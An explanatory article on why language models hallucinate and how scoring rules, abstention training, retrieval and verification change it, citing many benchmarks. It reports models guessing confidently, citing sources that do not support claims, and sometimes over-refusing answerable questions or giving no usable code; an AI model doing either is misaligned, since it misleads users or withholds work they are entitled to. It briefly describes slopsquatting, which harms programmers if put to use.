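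The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 percent, and its errors rose to 76.7 percent. Its accuracy had therefore been lower before because it declined more questions, not because it could answer fewer correctly.

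Comparing the two runs also gives a rough estimate of how many right answers GPT-5-mini lost through caution. When it answered an additional 61.7 percent of the questions, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9. The additional guesses were right about 9 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the questions it had chosen to answer in the first run. The model had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, though it also gave up some answers it could have got right.

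### Penalties and open rubrics

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *L* points, and declining earns zero. A model with probability *p* of being right should answer only if its expected score is above zero:

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If errors carry no penalty, the threshold *t* is 0 and guessing is always the better choice. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50 percent, 3 points to 75 percent, and 9 points to 90 percent. If a model would be picking a date blindly from 365, any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes declining better.

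A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving a fraction *t* of a point for declining. If "I don't know" scores 0.75 and a wrong answer scores zero, a guess scores better on average than declining only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because they found it easier to explain.

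Choosing *L* is difficult because some errors do more harm than others. Inventing the meaning of an abbreviation usually does little harm, while overstating how much weight an elevator can carry might kill someone. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't set a number. A model that isn't told the penalty is also like a student who doesn't know how an exam will be marked. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which give the scoring rule with each question. A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, and a tester can check whether it does so by asking the same questions with different penalties.

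They tried this in February 2026 on four then-recent models, again using SimpleQA, to see whether the scores would make a developer want to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it declines. Each cell in the table shows the average score per question without the check and then with it.

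| Model | No rubric, errors free | No rubric, errors cost 1 | Rubric stated, errors free | Rubric stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

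The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. When the rubric was stated, the check helped every model, including at penalties of 3 and 9.

In the third column, the rubric told the models never to decline, so the researchers used the check to have them pick the better of their two answers. The small gains of 0.01 or 0.02 there come from having a second attempt to choose from, and aren't evidence about declining. The second column shows that the check raises scores under a penalty even if the model isn't told about the penalty. An open rubric also lets the model adapt to the penalty. Without any check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

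The models adapted only partly. When told that a wrong answer carried a penalty of 3 or 9, all four unaided models still guessed so often that they scored below zero. They would have done better by declining every question.

Subtracting the second column from the first gives each model's error rate. With the check, Gemini's errors fell from 28 to 9 percent of questions and its right answers fell by 10 points, so it lost about one right answer for every two errors it avoided. The tradeoff was better for GPT-5, whose errors fell by 30 points and right answers by 7. The check discards some right answers because two attempts can disagree even when one of them is correct.

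Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how serious an error would be for them, so a test that doesn't state its scoring rules is closer to real use. Their three categories of right, wrong and declined also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess 3 July". And models don't always follow an instruction to answer only if they know, as DeepSeek-V3 showed when it gave wrong birthdays for Kalai.

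### Training a model to decline

The is-it-valid argument explains why a base model trained on text tends to guess. Developers can try to change that in post-training, but early post-training didn't clearly help. GPT-4's calibration got much worse after reinforcement learning. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

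Kalai and colleagues expect even a good assistant to lose this sort of calibration, because declining to answer departs from the training text. The change therefore doesn't prove that post-training causes hallucination, as is sometimes claimed. Users need the model's decision to answer, or the confidence it expresses, to match its chance of being right.

The most direct approach is refusal tuning, which trains a model on examples of declining. The examples have to fit the model, because a question that one model can't answer may be easy for another. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model questions with known answers and sorted the questions by whether it answered correctly. They then trained the model to add that it was sure after answers to the questions it had got right, and unsure after the others. This generalized to kinds of questions that were not in the training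 set. But sorting by right and wrong builds a fixed threshold into the examples. A question that the model gets right three times in ten has to be labeled either sure or unsure, regardless of how much an error would harm the eventual user.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid the fixed threshold by training a model to state its confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write an answer and then a number *q* between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

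$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A right answer given with confidence 0.9 earns a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at the same confidence, but only −0.01 if the model's stated confidence was 0.1. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so reporting confidence honestly doesn't conflict with accuracy. In the group's experiments, RLCR improved calibration without lowering accuracy, including on types of question the model hadn't trained on, while ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

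RLCR doesn't by itself stop a model from stating a false date. When a model doesn't know a birthday, its best response under RLCR is still to name one, with a confidence of about 0.003. The developer still has to hide answers below some confidence threshold or trust users to read the number. Kalai and colleagues make a related point about Humanity's Last Exam, which reports calibration error alongside accuracy. A model that always reported zero confidence would get a perfect calibration score if all its answers were wrong, and the worst possible score if they were all right, even though it would not have hallucinated.

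A third kind of training rewards declining directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the earlier formula, this sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50 percent. The training samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above their average.

Suppose a model attempts the same question four times and gives three wrong dates and one "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong scoring, all four responses earn zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing. With the new rewards, the average is −0.75 and only "I don't know" scores above it, so training makes that response more likely. A correct date would have scored higher still, so training doesn't encourage the model to decline questions it can answer reliably. But if the model never declines, the method has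 no "I don't know" responses to reinforce.

Wei and colleagues reported that their method reduced hallucination by 28.9 percent and improved truthfulness by 21.1 percent compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen and Llama models on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. The truthfulness score rewards right answers and penalizes errors.

### Declining too little and too much

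Some questions have no answer that a model could know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects such questions from 20 datasets. They include questions that rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information, ask for a subjective opinion or concern something nobody has found out. Some are mathematics problems from which the researchers removed a figure needed to solve them. Questions like these almost never appear in right-or-wrong tests, so a model trained to do well on those tests has little practice with them.

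The group tested 20 models. Larger models were not much better at declining than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models 24 percent worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training had concentrated. This fits the scoring-incentives explanation, since reasoning training usually rewards reaching a definite answer, but the comparison doesn't show that the reward caused the decline in performance. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

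Telling a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it has the evidence to answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions, most of which the accompanying text didn't properly answer. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut GPT-4o's hallucinations from 30 percent to none. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten questions that the text did answer, though ten questions are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

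The scoring of a second test in the same study hides this drawback entirely. Hintsanen asked the models 100 general questions with no supporting text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was correct. GPT-4o declined all 100 and got a perfect score, although it may well have been able to answer many of them correctly. A test of declining has to include questions the model can answer and penalize it for refusing them.

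### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark along these lines. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote questions for experts in law, health, software and other fields, each with one short answer. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search or other tools. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong, but they aren't given a numerical penalty for wrong answers.

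Another language model sorts the responses into *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted. An answer of 25 when the exact figure is 24.8 counts as partially correct. The benchmark then defines

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partially. If a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 50 percent, even though only a quarter of its answers are wrong. By this formula, GPT-5-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 25 percent and o4-mini's 97 percent.

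The current version has 3,000 questions, after the firm dropped easy or published ones and repaired ambiguous ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort.

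The rate is a poor measure of how much a model knows. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 79 percent, and a net score of 67 after wrong answers are subtracted. It therefore answered about 12 percent of all questions wrongly, which is 57 percent of those it didn't get right, and this 57 percent is its rate. A model that knows more has fewer and probably harder questions left over, so the same rate means fewer false answers.

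The next table shows how four of these models would score if errors carried a larger penalty. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded, and the accuracy for Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score and hallucination rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 | Errors cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
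| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly the best when each wrong answer cancels one right answer. When a wrong answer cancels three, it scores about the same as the two Gemini models, and when a wrong answer cancels nine, Argon is best. Nobody told the models about the higher penalties, and Fable 5.2 might decline more often if told. But for a user who can't check the answers and would suffer badly from a wrong one, the model that answers the most questions correctly isn't necessarily the safest choice.

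Less guessing has sometimes come with lower accuracy. On the older question set, Argon was right 50 percent of the time, 5 points less than Google's previous large model and 13 less than GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Its net score of 42 was still almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 43, because it made far fewer errors. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reduced guessing with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, which scores 50 percent on the current questions.

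Effort also seems to matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort. This resembles what AbstentionBench found about reasoning, but one model at two settings is weak evidence, and at high effort the model may also have solved some questions it would otherwise have declined.

A model doesn't have to be large to decline when it should. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current list, at 8 percent.

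The scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticize has begun to change. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Artificial Analysis now also includes the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models, with a weight of 5 percent, compared with 10 percent for accuracy on the same questions. For a model with Carbon's results, answering one more question wrongly lowers the overall score about 1.4 times as much as answering it correctly raises it, so guessing helps only when the model's confidence is above about 58 percent. Most of the ranking's other components still give no credit for answering "I don't know".

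Chomsky and his co-authors say that language models can't escape two faults, committing to too much and committing to too little. The spread from 4 to 59 percent suggests that developers have a good deal of control over where a model falls between the two, since these models all learned from text and received much the same instructions. Google hasn't explained how it trained Argon to guess so rarely, so the figures don't show that any particular reward works.

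The results show that Argon isn't just declining questions at random. If Claude Opus 5.5 withheld answers at random until it got only 2.1 percent of questions wrong, the share it got right would fall from 65 percent to about 8 percent. Argon also gets only 2.1 percent wrong, but it gets 48 percent right, so something in the model must separate the answers it knows from those it would have to invent.

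## Supplying evidence by retrieval

A model that declines to give a person's birthday avoids a false answer, but the user still doesn't know the date. If a web page lists the date, a program can fetch the page and add its text to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe two stages. First, a search program uses the user's question to pick a handful of documents from a large collection. It may look for matching keywords, or it may turn the question and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and pick the documents whose lists are most like the question's. Many systems then filter the results and extract the useful passages. In the second stage, the unmodified model receives these passages along with the question and writes its answer, often citing the passages.

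If DeepSeek-V3's input included a page giving Adam Kalai's birthday, the model would only have to copy the date. One page is enough, so a fact that appears too rarely for a model to learn reliably may still be easy to retrieve. But if no document states the birthday, the search can only return pages about Kalai's papers and career, which don't help the model determine the date.

### Legal research tools

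After courts penalized lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, legal publishers promoted retrieval as the solution. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant American legal databases, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims in spring 2024 with 202 questions, ranging from bar exam problems to who wrote particular judicial opinions. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that they couldn't pick ones to make the tools look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

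LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 percent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research tool was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on 33 percent. It wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to include a false claim. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on just over one question in six, but more than 60 percent of its answers were incomplete, partly because it searched a much smaller collection.

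All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. However, the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. This may have encouraged it to guess, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of retrieval.

These figures are out of date, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study doesn't cover newer products such as Westlaw's CoCounsel and LexisNexis's Protégé. The problem persists, though. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), but one brief can't show how often the newer tools make errors.

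OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) compares models with web search switched on, using prompts representative of what people ask ChatGPT. GPT-5's responses were about 45 percent less likely to contain a factual error than those of the older GPT-4o. With extended reasoning, they were about 80 percent less likely to contain one than those of o3. These percentages compare one model with another, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from search, and the announcement doesn't report how many responses still contained errors.

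### Searches that miss

A search program can return the wrong document, or there may be no right one to find. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The search returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge, and the model presented it as the answer. The researchers think the embeddings probably matched because the document used the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff was named William Luther.

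Legal searches are especially difficult because a case with similar wording may not apply. It may come from another state or predate a change in the law. But searches also fail to find enough information for some general questions. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fetched five Wikipedia passages for each question in HotPotQA, a standard test with many questions that require facts from more than one page. The passages contained enough information to answer only about 44 percent of the questions. The figure was 77 percent on FreshQA, another test, for which people had chosen the web pages by hand. The researchers weren't trying to build the best possible search, so a better one might have found enough information for more of the HotPotQA questions.

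### Passages without the answer

Joren and colleagues call retrieved text sufficient if someone could use it to give a plausible, definite answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

A passage can be closely related to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks which laboratory housed the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that the error can result from a mistyped address is on the right topic but doesn't name the laboratory. Pages about Kalai's research would likewise be insufficient for a question about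 his birthday.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions by hand to see what models do with such passages. The passages were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52, although even the insufficient ones often mentioned the person or thing in the question. The table shows how often four models gave a wrong answer in each group, and the last column combines the two.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Wrong overall |
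|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 15% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 25% | 35% | 30% |

If *s* is the share of questions with sufficient passages, the overall error rate is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = s\,P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{sufficient}) + (1-s)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{insufficient}).$$

A perfect search would raise *s* to 1. If the error rates in the first column stayed the same, Claude's overall error rate would fall from 18 to 3 percent, but GPT-4o's only from 14 to 13 percent. So the value of better search depends heavily on the model. The samples are small, and models newer than these 2024 ones may behave differently.

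Insufficient passages may even be worse than none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2 percent of questions when given no passages and 66.1 percent when given insufficient ones. They suggest that having any related text makes a model more confident. Part of the increase may instead come from harder questions, because the first figure seems to cover all the questions and the second only those with insufficient passages.

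Joren and colleagues found that declining to answer whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many right answers, because the larger models answered 35 to 62 percent of such questions correctly on the standard tests. Sometimes the model could supply the missing fact from its training, and sometimes it could guess between two options. The group trained a small program to decide when to withhold an answer, using both the model's stated confidence and a second model's classification of the passages as sufficient or insufficient. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy on the questions answered by up to about 10 percentage points, though on one set of questions it made no difference for Gemma.

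### Images that were never there

Evidence can also be missing altogether. OpenAI tested this case by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. Unlike a person's birthday, the absence of an image is a fact about the model's own input, so the model doesn't need a search to establish it.

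The low figure for GPT-5 doesn't hold for every test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 fields, from medicine to everyday scenes, without supplying the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. Adding the kind of instructions testers commonly use raised the rate to between 90 and 100 percent for most models. The behaviour therefore depends a good deal on the wording and the type of question.

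The invented details could do harm. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It often answered that the image was normal or that it couldn't give a diagnosis, but more of its answers overall named diseases, including skin cancer and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment. A patient whose photo failed to upload might therefore be told they have melanoma.

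Ordinary test scores can hide this problem, because a right answer doesn't show that a model used the evidence it had. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from six widely used tests, four models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy. The group also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test. Without the X-rays, it beat the average radiologist by more than 10 percent on new questions from the same test.

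### Memory against documents

Even when the retrieved passages contain the answer, a model may rely on associations from its training instead. Hu and colleagues found something similar with questions like the one about the car wash, but their experiments didn't involve retrieval, so they are only indirect evidence of how models use retrieved passages.

In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) tried to measure this directly in four small open models. To measure how much a model uses the retrieved documents, they compared its next-token probabilities when given those documents and when given random ones. They called the size of the change *E*. If a page gives Kalai's birthday but the model is just as likely to write "3 July" when given an unrelated page, it isn't using the page.

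A second score, *I*, is meant to capture how much the model draws on what it learned in training. The researchers read a provisional next token from each layer of the model and check how late the final choice emerges. They take a late choice as a sign that the layers are adding information from memory. The overall score for each token is

$$H = \lambda I - (1-\lambda)E,$$

with λ set to one half, and they average it over the answer. A high score means that the model seems to be relying on memory more than on the documents.

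The score's AUROC for detecting hallucinations ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 on one collection of answers written from documents, and from 0.92 to 0.99 on another. It usually beat the alternatives, but sometimes only slightly. Its AUROC with the smallest Llama 2 model on the second collection was 0.915, compared with 0.910 for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its words.

These results support the idea that models hallucinate more when they neglect the documents, but they don't prove that memory is the cause, because a late choice could also mean that the question was hard. As a check, Yeh and colleagues confirmed that *I* was higher when the models had no documents, as it should be if it measures reliance on memory.

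### Sources that are wrong

A model that follows its documents will repeat their mistakes. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly caused soreness and dark eyelids. The team described it in a blog post and two fake research papers. They left plenty of clues that it was invented, including a university that doesn't exist and an acknowledgement thanking a professor at Starfleet Academy, the training school in *Star Trek*. The name was also a clue, because doctors use "mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eye problems.

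Several chatbots nevertheless presented the condition as real. Microsoft Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Some people missed the clues too. An article in the medical journal *Cureus* cited one of the fake papers, and the journal retracted the article in March 2026. After *Nature* reported on the experiment in April, several chatbots began giving corrected answers.

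The chatbots' answers show that an invented source can mislead them, but not how often this happens. They might have learned of the condition from training text or from a search, and retrieval offers no protection in either case. Joren and colleagues don't require a text to be true to count as sufficient, so by their definition even a fake paper about bixonimania would be sufficient for a question about its cause. Knowing what is physically possible wouldn't help either, because the laws of nature don't rule out an eye condition caused by screens. A system would have to judge whether the source was trustworthy. The references to *Star Trek* would help, but a program that fetched only a passage about symptoms would leave them out.

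A source can also go out of date. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to a different case that was real and still valid but described the old standard.

### Citations that don't support the answer

Sometimes the document is correct but the model misreports it. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite in that case. In another answer, the tool took a promise about intellectual property made by the defendant, a video game company, and attributed it to the court. Legal opinions are particularly easy to misread in this way because they set out arguments that the court then rejects.

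LexisNexis promised hallucination-free linked citations, but that could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues argue that citing a real case for a claim it doesn't support may be more dangerous than inventing a case, because a quick search exposes an invented case, while a reader has to read and understand a real one to find the error.

A false claim may also have no citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool added citations after writing its text and did not cite cases that Westlaw marks as no longer good law. In one answer, the tool stated an exception to a legal rule using wording from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled. The decision appeared only in the search results below the answer, so a lawyer who checked just the citations in the text would have missed the problem.

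## Checking answers after they are written

Verification means checking an answer after it is written, as a lawyer does by looking up every case in a drafted brief. The model that wrote the answer can check it, as can another model or an outside test, such as a search of a library catalogue. Verification helps most when checking an answer is easier than producing one.

Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding one. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, a solver has to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or", as in "x or y or not z". A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible combinations, but if it has 400 clauses, anyone can check a proposed solution by looking up at most 1,200 values.

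NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has proved whether a computer could also solve all of them quickly, a question known as P versus NP. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if a computer could do this, it could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

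A solution to 3-SAT is easy to check because the puzzle and the solution together contain everything the checker needs. A claim that no solution exists has no known check that is always short. A birthday is even harder to check because an answer such as "3 July" comes with no evidence. The checker needs the same record that the model lacked when it answered, so checking the date is as hard as finding it.

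### Self-checking

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way for a model to review its own answer in four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the question and the draft, and writes questions that could expose mistakes in the draft.
3. It answers those questions and compares the results with the draft.
4. It writes a revised answer.

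Suppose a draft lists Edward Witten among the winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model then answers a separate question about whether Witten won the prize, and if the answer is no, it removes the name. This can work because models sometimes fail to use a fact that they can state when asked directly, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the pairs of scientists. One version of the method puts each checking question in its own prompt, without the draft, so that the model can't copy its earlier mistake.

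The method helps much less when the model doesn't know the fact, because a model that reviews its guess at Adam Kalai's birthday can only guess again. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialized fields such as engineering.

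Early results on reasoning problems were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models of the time could not improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and reviewing could even make their answers worse. Some arithmetic shows how. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

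$$(1-a)f - ab.$$

If 80 of 100 answers are right, a review that corrects 30 percent of the wrong ones but makes 10 percent of the right ones wrong fixes six answers and spoils eight, leaving 78 right. A more accurate model has to be more selective about which answers it changes, because it has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

Finding the mistake seems to have been the weak point. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models could correct errors if they were told where the errors were. According to *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), the same work showed that leading models missed mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases. Challenges from a user lowered models' accuracy in the experiment behind *Are You Sure?* (2023).

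These studies mostly tested models that had not been trained to check their work. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn by reinforcement on problems with definite answers, so if rechecking a step leads to more right answers, training makes rechecking more common. Reasoning helped with counting letters and, for some models, with the questions about scientists, but in both cases the gain could have come from planning the answer better rather than from checking it. The 2023 conclusion looks out of date for problems that a model can work through in writing, but it still holds for facts the model doesn't know.

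A newer test suggests that self-review may add little when the answer depends on a fact. Programmers use packages, ready-made code that they download by name, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured how often this happened with eight models, some of them very small. Of the Python packages they recommended, 24.7 percent were invented. Self-refinement, in which a model revises its own output, lowered the figure to 19.0 percent. Always taking the most probable next token, with no review, lowered it to 19.3 percent, so self-refinement may have helped no more than a change in sampling would. Retrieval lowered it to 11.5 percent.

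### Checking by another model

A second model may have information that the first one lacks. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, had AI check a few dozen published papers over several months. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports that the AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. One was in a proof that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written and had wondered about for some time.

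Five correct flags out of five is impressive, but a checker whose flags were right only 55 percent of the time would still get five in a row about one time in 20. Nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. A mathematical proof is also much easier to check than a bare fact, because its reasoning is on the page.

False approvals matter most when the first model is usually wrong. Suppose it writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are valid, and the checker accepts all the valid ones and 5 percent of the invalid ones. The checker then accepts 145 proofs, of which 45, or 31 percent, are invalid. Although it rejects 95 percent of invalid proofs, a mathematician would still have to check the accepted ones again before using them.

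The two models may also make the same mistakes, because models learn from much the same text. A birthday misprinted in a widely copied obituary could mislead them all. If each model is wrong about one question in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one in 100. But when five models from four companies answered the same programming questions in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), all five invented the same 104 package names. So many names are possible that unrelated errors would hardly ever coincide like that.

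Most invented names are not shared between models, however. In an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81 percent of the distinct invented names each came from only one of 16 models, so a second model might catch many of them. The models in both studies wrote code but did not check each other's, so the results show how much their inventions overlap but not how accurate a model would be as a checker.

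### Looking up packages and papers

A program can check whether a package exists without using a model. Python packages are listed in a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript packages in one called npm. The usual installation commands look in these registries, so they can't install a package whose name is missing.

Spracklen and colleagues checked 576,000 code samples from models released in 2023 and 2024 against registry lists. According to Churilov, commercial models invented an average of 5.2 percent of the packages they mentioned, and openly available models invented 21.7 percent. The Spracklen study collected 205,474 different invented names. Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, then looked up the doubtful names in the live registries in November, by two methods and on two days. The table shows the results.

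| Model | Invented, of packages mentioned | Answers with an invented package | Declined or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

DeepSeek's model, the openly available one, no longer stands out, but the best of the five models did no better than the best in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo at 3.6 percent. GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of the packages it mentioned but had the fewest answers with an invented package, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions.

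Even this simple check can go wrong. Churilov's earlier versions used old lists of packages and counted some correct code as invented. For example, Python code that uses the package opencv-python contains the line "import cv2", so a program that looks for a package called "cv2" has the wrong name. Correcting such mistakes lowered every model's measured rate by about a fifth.

An attacker can defeat this check by finding out which package names models tend to invent, registering one and filling it with malicious code, a trick called slopsquatting. The package then passes the check, and the programmer installs it. This still seems to be rare. About 1 percent of the invented names gained a real package within six months, though one of those packages contained malware, and at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

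A developer can also apply the registry check earlier. *PackMonitor* (2026) is meant to prevent invented package names altogether by checking names while the model is still writing.

References to scientific papers are harder to check because no registry covers them all. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with wrong details, such as the wrong authors or year. A title search can fail in either case, or because a real paper is missing from the database. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an automatic search found no matching title for 239 of 904 references in computing education papers. The researchers called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches also failed and some of its details were demonstrably false.

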